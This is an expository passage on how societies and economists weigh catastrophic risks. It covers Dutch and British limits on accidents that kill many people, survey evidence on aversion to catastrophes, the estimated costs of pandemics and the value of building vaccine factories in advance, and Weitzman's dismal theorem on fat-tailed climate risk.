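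The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety in Great Britain, sets its limit at a single point instead of along a line. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (HSE, 2001) classes the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That is 500 times the Dutch limit at 50 deaths, which is 1 in 2.5 million a year. Because the British limit has no slope, it doesn't specify how much rarer a 500-death accident must be than a 50-death one.

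HSE took its limit from a political decision about the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. In Parliament's discussions, ministers judged the risk there to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. *Societal risk criteria*, from the safety consultancy TÜV Rheinland, shows that national limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and questions the merits of the Dutch limit because it is so restrictive.

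Neither limit is absolute. The Dutch line is an "orienting value" rather than a legal maximum, and municipalities have had some freedom to depart from it, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020). In Britain, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* sets out a policy of not forcing companies to reduce purely societal risks, as opposed to high risks to particular individuals. But companies must consider how many people could die at once when they judge whether a safety measure costs too much, according to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*.

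The Dutch rules are also hard to reconcile with one another. *How safe is safe enough?* points out that cost-benefit analyses of Dutch flood defences count deaths linearly, so each death counts the same however many people drown at once. In chemical accidents, a death is given more weight when many people die together.

A limit line can even fail the safer of two plants. Suppose the only possible accident at plant A kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.2 in 10 million a year. Plant A fails the Dutch test. Plant B could have the same accident at 1 in 10 million, and another that kills 10 people at 99 in 10 million. It passes, although its expected deaths are nine times higher. Plant B is still worse if each death toll is squared before averaging, which is the weighting the line is supposed to express. The test goes wrong because it depends only on the point where a plant's curve is highest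 relative to the line. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis. A catastrophe-averse analyst could avoid this fault by adding up the weighted deaths from every possible accident.

The Netherlands has moved away from the curves because a review found that they didn't match how officials and residents thought about risk. Under the country's new Environment Act, authorities instead map the areas around a site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. They must still consider the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving. The province of South Holland also keeps an orienting value in its own rules, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Overzicht verschillen huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*. Britain has made no such change, and in June 2025 HSE said it was republishing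 its framework online and did not intend to alter the principles.

### What people choose when asked

In most surveys, people accept rare, severe accidents more readily than many small ones. The NRC wrote in 1975 that the public seemed to have the opposite preference. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from studies in which people made choices about other people's lives. Thirteen show catastrophe acceptance, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

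Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1984) asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 percent chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though making the large accidents less frequent would have cut expected deaths by 10 percent.

Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes (1995) asked 222 people about accidents on the London Underground. Only 20 percent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 percent thought the separate accidents were worse. When respondents had to allocate a safety budget, 23 percent preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents.

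Later researchers tried to measure how strong the preference is with choice experiments, in which people choose between policies that differ in the frequency and size of accidents. The researchers infer from the choices how much weight people give to each. Rheinberger (2010) did this for road accidents and modelled the harm of an accident as its number of deaths raised to a power. A power of 1 counts each death equally, however many people die at once, and the Dutch line implies a power of 2. He estimated 0.84, which makes an accident that kills six people as bad as about 4.5 accidents that kill one each. Under the Dutch line, it would be as bad as 36.

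Some studies found aversion to many deaths at once. Itaoka and colleagues (2006) ran a choice experiment on the risks of generating electricity, in which a nuclear accident could kill thousands. Respondents paid more attention to the number of deaths in such an accident than to its probability. Hubert and colleagues (1991) interviewed 22 senior French administrators and asked how unlikely an accident killing 100 or 1,000 people would have to be to seem no worse than a 1 in 10 chance of one killing 10. The answers showed strong aversion. But these officials were responsible for local safety, and Rheinberger and Treich suspect they had other constraints in mind.

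All of these choices were hypothetical, and respondents usually didn't have to consider what safety would cost. Most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 people. A crash that kills 30 passengers doesn't threaten London, so people's answers about it are weak evidence of how they would weigh a loss large relative to the society that bears it.

### Framing, dread and blame

The wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice of two programmes against it. Under one, 400 people would certainly die, while the other carried a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the programmes were described this way, by the number of deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble, the more catastrophic option. When the same programmes were described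 by the number of people saved, 72 percent chose the certain outcome. James Druckman (2001) gave both numbers, and 43 percent chose the certain outcome, about midway between his results for the versions that gave only one.

Framing helps explain why surveys that ask about deaths find so little aversion to catastrophes, but it doesn't explain the official rules, because FN curves also count deaths.

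Dread is a better explanation. People fear hazards they can't control, and Itaoka's respondents were thinking about a reactor while Rheinberger's were thinking about roads. The strict Dutch line applies to industrial plants, which residents have little control over. The Underground survey fits less well, since passengers can't control a train either.

If dread is the reason, weighting the number of deaths is a clumsy way to account for it. A higher value of a statistical life (VSL) for dreaded causes, like the values from the SARS survey in Taiwan, would apply even when those causes kill people one at a time. HSE's standard value for preventing a death was £1 million in 2001, but it considers higher values appropriate for risks to which people seem highly averse.

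Officials may also expect more blame for a large accident. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the British government introduced licences for adventure centres, although HSE notes that the past risk of death was low. Rheinberger's respondents, however, thought a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents, and they attributed rare large ones to chance. In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues (2012) found that members of the public gave priority to preventing frequent single deaths. About 40 percent of public administrators took each side, and the rest were indifferent. Together with the French interviews, this suggests that officials are less accepting of large accidents than the public is, but two studies can't establish that blame is the reason.

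### Sharing a risk fairly

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes can conflict with sharing risk fairly. Suppose two workers must face independent risks of death that add up to 10 percent. If one takes the whole risk, they can't both die. If they share it equally, at 5 percent each, the chance that both die is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 either way.

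The same holds for any partial sharing. If the average risk is m and the workers' risks are m + d and m − d, the chance that both die is

(m + d)(m − d) = m² − d²

When two workers share a fixed total risk, the chance that both die rises as the gap between their individual risks narrows. A planner who always prefers the smaller chance of a double death must therefore put the whole risk on one worker.

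L. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin (1988) tested a similar choice. They told 53 people that 100 islanders had been exposed to a fatal disease and that serum was scarce. Equal doses for everyone would leave each islander with a 10 percent risk of death. Double doses for half the islanders would leave those 50 with a 5 percent risk and the other 50 with a 15 percent risk. All but one respondent chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance, because equal doses spread the possible death tolls more widely. But the standard deviation is 3.00 deaths with equal doses and 2.96 with unequal ones, so the respondents were almost certainly choosing fairness and paying little attention to the spread.

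Keeney's conflict between sharing risk equally and avoiding large death tolls is real but usually small in a large population. If a million people each face an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the standard deviation of the death toll is about 10. It is still about 10 if the same total risk falls on only half of them. Large death tolls mostly come from a common cause, such as an explosion or an epidemic, and regulators can often reduce that kind of risk without treating anyone unfairly.

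The conflict also depends on assuming that the risks are independent. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, each has a 50 percent risk, which is fair beforehand, but one always dies and the other lives. Some people would rather share the same fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly when one of four planes has a hidden defect. Each person's risk is 1 in 4 however they travel, and Schelling thought they should fly together, because then none of them would be left to grieve.

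Catastrophe aversion conflicts more seriously with people's own safety. Suppose a town of 1,000 people faces a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies. The Dutch weighting squares the number of deaths, so the expected harm is 1,000² × 1/1,000 = 1,000. A policy that removes this risk but is certain to kill 31 residents, chosen at random, has an expected harm of 31² = 961, so a planner using this weighting would prefer it. Yet the policy would raise each resident's risk of death from 0.1 percent to 3.1 percent. Residents who cared only about their own survival would all reject it.

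### Counting further losses directly

The residents might care about more than their own survival. If the town disappears, its school, businesses and local government disappear too, whereas 1,000 deaths spread across a country would leave such institutions in place. A large accident can also destroy trust in an industry or a regulator. Dutch officials had something like this in mind, since Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving describes the risk of many simultaneous deaths as a measure of social disruption.

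The number of deaths is a poor measure of disruption. The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005 injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, so an FN curve would omit it. HSE reports that an inquiry put the explosion's economic impact at £1 billion, which is equivalent to 1,000 deaths at HSE's value of £1 million per death.

An analyst can instead estimate these losses and add them to the value of the deaths. With a VSL of $10 million, preventing an accident that kills 10 people is worth $100 million. The Dutch weighting treats an accident that kills 1,000 as 10,000 times as bad, so if it were used to set a price, preventing that accident would be worth $1 trillion. The deaths account for only $10 billion of this, so the other losses would have to reach $990 billion, about ten times what Fukushima cost outside the plant. If they came to $20 billion, each death would get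 a weight of 3 instead of 100.

Supporters of a weight can reply that lost trust is hard to price and that analysts often leave out what they can't price. A modest weight may then be better than nothing. But a weight as steep as the Dutch line is hard to defend on these grounds. An analyst who uses a weight and also adds the further losses will count those losses twice.

Direct estimates are least reliable for the largest disasters. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that courts would still operate after a large asteroid impact. Losses of that kind depend on whether a society can recover, and economists cannot price that using Underground passengers' answers or the bill for an oil depot.

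## What pandemics are expected to cost and what preparation is worth

A severe pandemic can kill tens of millions of people, but economists who estimate the cost of pandemics usually give no extra weight to deaths that happen together. For each level of severity, they value the deaths with the value of a statistical life (VSL), add the lost income and multiply the total by the yearly probability of a pandemic that severe. The sum across all levels is the expected yearly loss, which governments can compare with the yearly cost of preparing.

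### From deaths to dollars

In *Pandemic risk* (2018), Fan, Jamison and Summers estimated the expected loss from influenza pandemics in a world of 7.35 billion people. They called a pandemic severe if it would kill more than 10 in every 10,000 people, or about 7 million worldwide, and moderately severe if it would kill fewer.

| | Moderately severe pandemic | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 2.0% | 1.6% |
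| Average deaths per 10,000 people | 2.5 | 58 |
| Expected deaths per year | 37,000 | 680,000 |
| Expected value of those deaths per year | about $25 billion | about $465 billion |
| Expected lost income per year | $16 billion | $64 billion |

Expected deaths are the chance of a pandemic multiplied by its death rate and the population. For moderately severe pandemics, this is 0.02 × 2.5/10,000 × 7.35 billion, or about 37,000. Severe pandemics are a little less frequent but kill over 20 times as many people, so they account for about 95 percent of the value of the lives lost.

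Fan and colleagues assumed that a moderately severe pandemic would reduce world income by 1 percent for a year and a severe one by 4 percent. World income was $80 trillion, so a 4 percent loss gives an expected loss of $51 billion a year from severe pandemics. They published $64 billion, which matches a 5 percent loss. Either figure is small next to the value of the deaths. Together, lost income and deaths come to about $570 billion a year. The journal version gives a total of about $500 billion, or 0.6 percent of world income, including lost income.

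These totals depend heavily on whose VSL the analyst uses. Fan and colleagues valued a 1 in 10,000 risk of death at 1.6 percent of a year's income in rich countries and 0.7 percent in the poorest. That is about $6.6 million per death in rich countries and $55,000 in the poorest, before adjusting for age. As a result, rich countries account for 37 percent of the dollar loss with only 4 percent of the expected deaths. If every death were valued at $6.6 million, the yearly loss would be about $4.7 trillion. The lower values reflect poor people's limited ability to pay for safety and don't measure how much they want to live.

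Averaged over all years, pandemic influenza adds about 1 in 10,000 to a person's yearly risk of death, which is small enough to value by multiplying it by the VSL. Once a severe pandemic has begun, the risk is about 58 in 10,000, and the same multiplication overstates what people could pay to avoid it.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Moderately severe influenza pandemics are common enough to count. Fan and colleagues found six since 1700 for which they could estimate the death toll, and assumed two per century. But only the 1918 pandemic was severe, so for severe pandemics they fitted a curve to estimates from AIR Worldwide, a company that models disasters for insurers. If s is the number of deaths per 10,000 Americans, the yearly chance of a pandemic at least that deadly is

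r(s) = (1 + 5.4s)^(−4/3)

This curve has a fat tail. Fan and colleagues compared it with a thin-tailed exponential curve that implies the same expected deaths from severe pandemics.

| Deaths per 10,000 Americans | Average wait, fat-tailed curve | Average wait, exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63 years | 10 years |
| 8.8 (a modern repeat of 1918) | 175 years | 150 years |
| 30 | 875 years | 27 million years |

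The two curves give nearly the same return period for a repeat of 1918, the only severe pandemic on record, but their return periods for a pandemic three times worse differ by a factor of 30,000. AIR's own estimate of the return period for the worst of these was 1,000 years.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) uses a much longer record that covers all infectious diseases. It includes 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and measures each by its intensity, defined as deaths per 1,000 people in the world per year. It leaves out later epidemics because vaccines and drugs had changed how epidemics end. The intensities followed a power law in which an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times rarer.

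They assumed that this pattern has stayed the same for 400 years while the number of epidemics has risen and fallen. Around 1918, the average wait for a pandemic as intense as that year's influenza was 91 years. At the rate of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019, the wait was 400 years. It could fall to 127 years if environmental change triples the rate at which new diseases emerge.

Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic as intense as Covid-19 occurs once every 59 years on average. Lockdowns and contact tracing reduced Covid-19's intensity, which one modelling study suggested would otherwise have been eight times higher in some countries. At that intensity, Covid-19 would have been a once-in-209-years event. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used a corrected version of Marani and colleagues' study and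 got 105 years instead of 59.

### Can anyone calculate the average?

If the tail is as fat as Marani and colleagues found, the expected number of deaths is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found a similar tail in the death tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll was 4.9 million, while the median was only 76,000. The Black Death alone accounts for nearly 40 percent of all the deaths.

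In a thin-tailed sample, the largest observation becomes a negligible share of the total as the sample grows. Cirillo and Taleb found no sign of this in the epidemics. Under their power law, a death toll ten times larger is only about four times rarer, which again implies an infinite average. Since no disease can kill more people than exist, they transformed the data to respect that limit, and the recalculated average rose from 4.9 million to 7 million. They concluded that a sample average understates the risk and that officials should plan for extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they choose the height of a dyke. Taleb (2020) adds in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that risk managers shouldn't rely on an expected average or any other single estimate unless they have a real reason to treat the case as special.

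Their estimate of the tail is uncertain. The average is infinite if their tail parameter is above 1. They estimated the parameter at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so 1 is only about 1.2 standard errors lower.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fits the death tolls of the same 72 epidemics just as well. When he simulated 72 epidemics from it, the largest one dominated the total death toll much as the Black Death does in the real data. A power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 epidemics that killed more than 350,000 people.

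Corral is right that the data can't establish a power law. His fitted distribution has a finite average, but that average is about 25 million deaths per epidemic, or 14 million if no toll can exceed today's population. Both figures are well above the sample average of 4.9 million, so Cirillo and Taleb's warning about sample averages holds even if they chose the wrong distribution.

Marani and colleagues disagree with Cirillo and Taleb more about how to use the tail than about its shape. Cirillo and Taleb estimated how large epidemics are but not how often they occur, and they distrust decisions based on averages. Marani and colleagues calculated yearly probabilities, which a cost-benefit analysis needs. They also measured intensity instead of total deaths to avoid making assumptions about an upper limit.

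Glennerster and colleagues needed a limit on pandemic intensity to calculate an expected loss, so they assumed that no pandemic could exceed the highest credible estimate for 1918, 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year. Applying their published formula to 7.9 billion people shows how much the expected loss depends on this limit.

| Most intense pandemic allowed (deaths per 1,000 people per year) | Expected deaths per year |
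|---|---|
| 8.9 | 190,000 |
| 17.8 | 240,000 |
| 35.6 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 (everyone dies) | 850,000 |

Halving or doubling the limit changes expected deaths by about a quarter, but removing it more than triples them. Almost all of that increase comes from pandemics worse than any in the data. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to such pandemics and estimated that one that kills most of humanity would occur on average within 12,000 years. Four centuries of records are too short to test that estimate. An expected loss is therefore usable for pandemics up to about the size of the one in 1918, provided that everyone understands that the limit is a choice.

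### Covid-19 as a test

In the first months of Covid-19, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, asked how much consumption society would give up to avoid all the deaths. Their first approximation was

x = δ × v × L

Here δ is the share of the population that would die, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and L is how many more years the average victim would have lived. They set v at 6, based on a VSL of $10.8 million, and L at 14.5 years. With a death rate of 0.44 percent, x is 0.0044 × 6 × 14.5, or 38 percent of one year's consumption.

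This treats every dollar given up as equally painful. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the share becomes x/(1 + x), which is 28 percent. With the 0.81 percent death rate from an early Imperial College London study, the same correction lowers the share from 70 percent to 41 percent.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses Covid-19 as a benchmark for spending on AI risk and reports the result as 28 percent of GDP. The original figure is a share of consumption, which makes up about two-thirds of US GDP, so the equivalent is nearer 19 percent of GDP. That is also the most society would pay to avoid every death, so a lockdown that prevented half of them would be worth less.

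The choice to value years of life affects the result more than the curvature does. If each victim counted for the full VSL, x would be 106 percent and the final answer 51 percent. Hall and colleagues report that other economists, who made choices like this in 2020, valued the American lives at stake at $7.9 trillion to $65 trillion. Their own estimate was $6.1 trillion at the higher death rate. The largest figure assumed 7.2 million deaths and 50 lost years for each. Many people find it reasonable to count life-years, but doing so makes an 80-year-old's death count for much less than a 30-year-old's. It therefore gives less weight to a pandemic that kills mainly old people, as Covid-19 did, than to one that kills young adults, as influenza did in 1918.

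According to Jones, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP and about 0.3 percent of its people during the pandemic. Hall and colleagues' method values those deaths at about 21 percent of a year's consumption, or 14 percent of GDP. So the deaths cost more than three times as much as the lost output, even after adjusting for the victims' ages. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent of GDP was the right amount to give up for the lives that people saved by staying at home.

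Glennerster and colleagues cite estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths worldwide, $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, and $10 to $17 trillion in lost future earnings from school closures. At their global value of a statistical life of $1.3 million, the deaths amount to a loss of $9 to $17 trillion, about the same as the lost output.

Covid-19 killed about 9 to 17 people per 10,000, which puts it on the border between Fan and colleagues' categories of moderately severe and severe pandemics. Lost output came to about a sixth of a year's world income, compared with the 4 percent they assumed for a severe pandemic. Some of that loss probably had other causes, since the figure compares actual output with forecasts from before the pandemic. But the gap is large enough to suggest that their estimates of lost income were too low, perhaps by a factor of three or four. An earlier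 version of their work, *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers 2016), put lost income at about 40 percent of the total cost of a moderately severe pandemic and 12 percent of the cost of a severe one, and left out schooling altogether.

### Building vaccine factories in advance

Countries waited months or years for enough Covid-19 vaccine. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that having capacity three months earlier to make 1.5 billion courses a year would have been worth $1.3 trillion. They propose that governments build enough capacity before the next pandemic to vaccinate 70 percent of the world within six months.

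The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. At the paper's discount rate of 4 percent, the yearly payments have a present value of $5 billion ÷ 0.04 = $125 billion, so the whole programme costs about $185 billion.

They combined the corrected frequencies with the losses from deaths, output and schooling, and found that the expected losses from all future pandemics have a present value of $17.8 trillion, equivalent to $712 billion a year. Covid-19 offers a rough check on this figure. Its deaths, lost output and lost schooling cost about $33 to $48 trillion, so one such pandemic every 105 years would cost $310 to $450 billion a year, not counting worse pandemics.

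The programme has an expected net present value of $735 billion. Compared more fairly, with a government that starts building when the pandemic arrives, it still gains more than $500 billion. But $735 billion is only about 4 percent of the expected losses. The programme looks good because it is cheap. It would not prevent most of the damage, because people die while a vaccine is being developed and tested, before factories can make it.

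### If the losses are overstated

There are good reasons to think some of these estimates are too high. The curves are based mostly on death tolls from before antibiotics and intensive care. Fan and colleagues call 1918 an outlier that coincided with a world war, and they acknowledge that a rival model produces fewer expected deaths than theirs. Their estimate of 720,000 deaths a year covers only influenza, yet it is three times the number implied by Glennerster and colleagues' formula. A VSL that ignores age also overstates the loss if the next pandemic mostly kills old people. If each victim had 14.5 years left to live instead of about 40, the value of the deaths would fall by nearly two-thirds.

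Other omissions lower the estimates. Neither group priced the suffering of people who fall ill and recover, and Glennerster and colleagues left out the misery of social distancing. Fan and colleagues report that adding other known pathogens could raise the risk by about half.

The case for the factories holds even if pandemic losses are much lower than estimated, assuming that the programme's benefits are proportional to those losses and that all of its $185 billion is extra spending. A net gain of $500 billion then requires extra benefits of $685 billion, and the programme breaks even at 27 percent of that. This would happen if pandemics like Covid-19 occurred about once every 390 years instead of every 105. In Glennerster and colleagues' most optimistic scenarios, the yearly loss is still above $350 billion, about half of their main estimate, so the programme's benefits would still exceed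 its cost.

The benefits could also fall short if the factories don't work as planned. They might be built for a type of vaccine that fails against the next virus, or governments might let them decay. Glennerster and colleagues allow for failed vaccines and for people who refuse them, but errors in separate assumptions compound. If pandemics are half as frequent as they assumed and half of the capacity is useless, the benefits drop to about $170 billion and the programme loses money. That combination is pessimistic but not absurd. A government worried about this could start with a smaller programme and test the factories regularly.

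### Why the factories go unbuilt

A drug company that builds spare capacity earns nothing from it in most years, and in a pandemic it can't charge close to the full value of ending the crisis sooner. Glennerster, Che and colleagues conclude in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that manufacturers often lack sufficient incentives to expand capacity or move quickly. Governments would therefore have to pay for the extra capacity.

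Governments have a weaker version of the same problem. A country that prepares in advance needs less of the world's vaccine supply during a pandemic, which leaves more for everyone else, so each country would like others to pay for preparation. But free riding can't explain why rich countries don't prepare for themselves. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, the United States would gain $61 billion over the status quo by acting alone ($183 per person), and Brazil would gain $15 billion ($70 per person), so the model predicts that at least some countries will invest even without a treaty.

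Electoral timing may explain more. If a pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19 comes once in 105 years, a government with a four-year term has about a 4 percent chance of facing one. It would pay most of the $60 billion, and a successor would probably get the credit. Voters can see idle factories but not the deaths those factories will one day prevent. Fan and colleagues suspect a similar problem with malaria programmes, since some governments may cut control efforts too early once those efforts have made the disease rare.

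The distribution of deaths matters for an international fund. In Fan and colleagues' estimates, about 96 percent of expected influenza deaths are outside rich countries, which have most of the money. A rich government that counts only its own citizens would buy just enough capacity for them.

Existing capacity can also disappear. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago warned, in a summary of an early version of the vaccine study, that factories built to make mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 were already at risk of closing. Keeping a factory open usually costs less than building a new one, so keeping these open would have been among the cheapest ways to prepare.

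## Climate change and the argument that the worst outcomes dominate

To estimate the expected loss from climate change, as from pandemics, analysts must choose how bad the worst outcome can be. For climate change, that choice can determine the estimate. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that when people have limited evidence about a risk with no known upper limit, standard theory implies that protection against it has infinite value. He called this result the dismal theorem. Economists still disagree about whether the infinite value is due to the nature of climate change or only to a utility formula chosen for convenience.

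### How hot it could get

Weitzman's main example was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2007 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gave a best estimate of 3°C and did not rule out values well above 4.5°C. Weitzman averaged the upper ends of the estimates in 22 published studies and estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C.

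He then allowed for carbon that warming could release from permafrost and other soils, which most climate models left out. Climate sensitivity follows the formula

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

where 1.2°C is the warming without feedbacks and g is the strength of the feedbacks. If S is 3°C, g is 0.6. Adding 0.067 to g, an estimate of the effect of the released carbon, raises S only to 3.6°C. But if S is 10°C, g is already 0.88, and the same addition raises S to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded his results to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

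Weitzman's estimates of the chance of extreme warming now look too high. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that combining independent studies should narrow the range, so averaging their upper ends overstates the risk. Replying to an earlier version of this critique, Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, conceded the point in principle but found even a 2 percent chance of such warming disturbing. The IPCC's 2021 assessment also narrowed the range, which leaves less room for extreme values. Weitzman's theorem doesn't depend on any of these figures.

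### How limited data lead to an infinite price

Let C be average consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Let y = ln C be its growth. With CRRA utility, an extra unit of consumption in that future is worth C^(−γ), which is the same as e^(−γy). The most that people today would pay for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is the average of this value over all possible futures:

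E[M] = β ∫ e^(−γy) f(y) dy

Here f(y) is the probability density of growth, β is a discount for impatience, and the integral runs over y from −∞ to ∞. Weitzman used this price to measure how much the uncertainty matters, because a guaranteed unit is worth more when the possible futures are worse.

If y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the price is finite:

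E[M] = β × exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

Suppose nobody knows s, the strength with which consumption could respond to greenhouse gases, and people have to estimate it from n observations. They start with a prior belief that gives each possible s a weight proportional to s^(−k). A larger k means more initial confidence that s isn't huge.

Averaging over every s consistent with the data turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails. With ten observations and k = 1, the chance that growth falls five estimated standard deviations below its mean is about 1 in 3,700. If s were known, the chance would be 1 in 3.5 million. More observations make the tail thinner, but with any finite number, the probability density in the tail still follows a power law, falling in proportion to 1/|y|^(n+k).

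As y falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability of y shrinks only as a power of y. The exponential eventually outgrows the power for any n and k and any γ above zero, so the integral has no finite value.

### What a lower floor does to the answer

Suppose that future consumption will either match today's level or fall to a tenth of that level, a hundredth, a thousandth, and so on. Suppose also that a fat-tailed hazard and a thin-tailed one each have a 1 in 100 chance of cutting consumption to a tenth or less. With the fat-tailed hazard, the chance of a fall to a hundredth or less is 1 in 1,600, and to a thousandth or less is 1 in 8,100. With the thin-tailed hazard, these chances are 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion billion.

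In the table, γ is 2 and there is no discount for impatience. The analyst chooses a floor for consumption and treats any lower level as equal to the floor.

| Lowest consumption allowed (today = 1) | Price of a guaranteed future unit, fat tail | Same, thin tail | Share of consumption worth paying to remove the hazard, fat tail | Same, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 8% | 8% |
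| 1/100 | 8.2 | 1.99 | 13% | 8% |
| 1/1,000 | 130 | 1.99 | 20% | 8% |
| 1/10,000 | 4,000 | 1.99 | 38% | 8% |

Lowering the floor from a tenth to a ten-thousandth multiplies the price under a fat tail by about 2,000 but barely changes the price under a thin tail. The share worth paying to remove the whole hazard rises more slowly because it cannot exceed 100 percent, but it reaches 90 percent with a floor of one millionth.

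At the lowest floor in the table, outcomes with a combined chance of 1 in 25,600 account for 98 percent of the fat-tailed price. Analysts often handle uncertainty by averaging the results of many randomly simulated futures. A simulation of 1,000 futures would include none of these rare outcomes 96 percent of the time. Weitzman warned that climate-economy models could go wrong in this way, and he urged modellers to sample the worst cases far more heavily.

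### A price on civilization

Weitzman did not think that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. To get a finite answer, he set the floor with something like the value of a statistical life (VSL). Let λ be the VSL divided by consumption per person. The consumption level D that is as bad as death is then

D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ − 1))

When γ is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Weitzman took λ to be roughly 100 for an individual, which puts the floor at about 1 percent. But the end of civilization might be much worse than the sum of the individual deaths, and for that case he considered a λ of 1,000 or more, which would put the floor at about 0.1 percent or lower.

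With γ at 2, the share of consumption worth paying to remove a probability q of falling to the floor is qλ/(1 + qλ). If q is 0.5 percent, the share is 33 percent when λ is 100, 83 percent when λ is 1,000, and 98 percent when λ is 10,000.

Weitzman called the floor ad hoc and defended it only as better than the alternatives. Evidence from small personal risks can't show what λ should be for a civilization. Better data don't solve the problem either, because although enough observations bring the price to its true value for any fixed floor, a low enough floor can push the price as high as one likes for any fixed number of observations. An analyst therefore can't justify the price without justifying the floor.

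### Asteroids and the two conditions

Nordhaus pointed out that if utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it was to hit the Earth. He used odds of 1 in 10 billion and far lower as examples. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* describes the same example with odds of 1 in 100 billion. Real societies, however, accept tiny risks of total loss when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

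This is a good argument against unlimited disutility, but it doesn't apply to Weitzman's version with a floor. With λ at 1,000, removing a 1 in 100 billion chance of disaster is worth 1 part in 100 million of consumption, or $800,000 for a world that consumes $80 trillion a year. For removing that risk to be worth $10 trillion, λ would have to be about 14 billion.

Nordhaus also argued that a fat tail alone does not make the price infinite. If the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k, the price is finite whenever γ < k + 1, so an infinite price requires both a fat enough tail (a small k) and strong enough risk aversion. In Weitzman's model any γ above zero is enough, but only because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which makes the tail extraordinarily fat. In the example above, a fall to a ten-thousandth is only about three times rarer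 than a fall to a thousandth, and this ratio shrinks with each further tenfold fall. Under an ordinary power law, the ratio would stay constant.

To measure how fat the tail is, Nordhaus collected data on falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than 50 percent occurred in 1.1 percent of country-years. The power laws he fitted had a parameter of about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.3 to 2.4 for the most severe. Using a round figure of 3, he concluded that an infinite price would require a γ of at least 4, which he considered higher than economists normally observe.

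That threshold seems to be too high by one. Nordhaus's estimates describe cumulative frequencies, so with a parameter of 3, a fall to half a given level is 2³, or 8, times rarer. The same halving multiplies the value of an extra unit by 2^γ, so the two effects cancel when γ is 3. For the worst collapses, a γ of about 2.3 would be enough, which is well within the range of estimates in the review that Hammitt cites. The countries in Nordhaus's data could also trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would be impossible in a global collapse. His evidence makes an infinite price look less inevitable than Weitzman suggested, but it doesn't rule one out.

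Nordhaus also tried to set an upper limit on climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Ice cores covering 400,000 years show temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together, partly because warming releases carbon dioxide. An estimate of climate sensitivity that ignores this reverse effect is too high, so it can serve as an upper limit. His estimate was about 11°C, and he suggested ruling out anything above 12°C. Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature would not help much, because nobody knows how much people would lose at such high temperatures.

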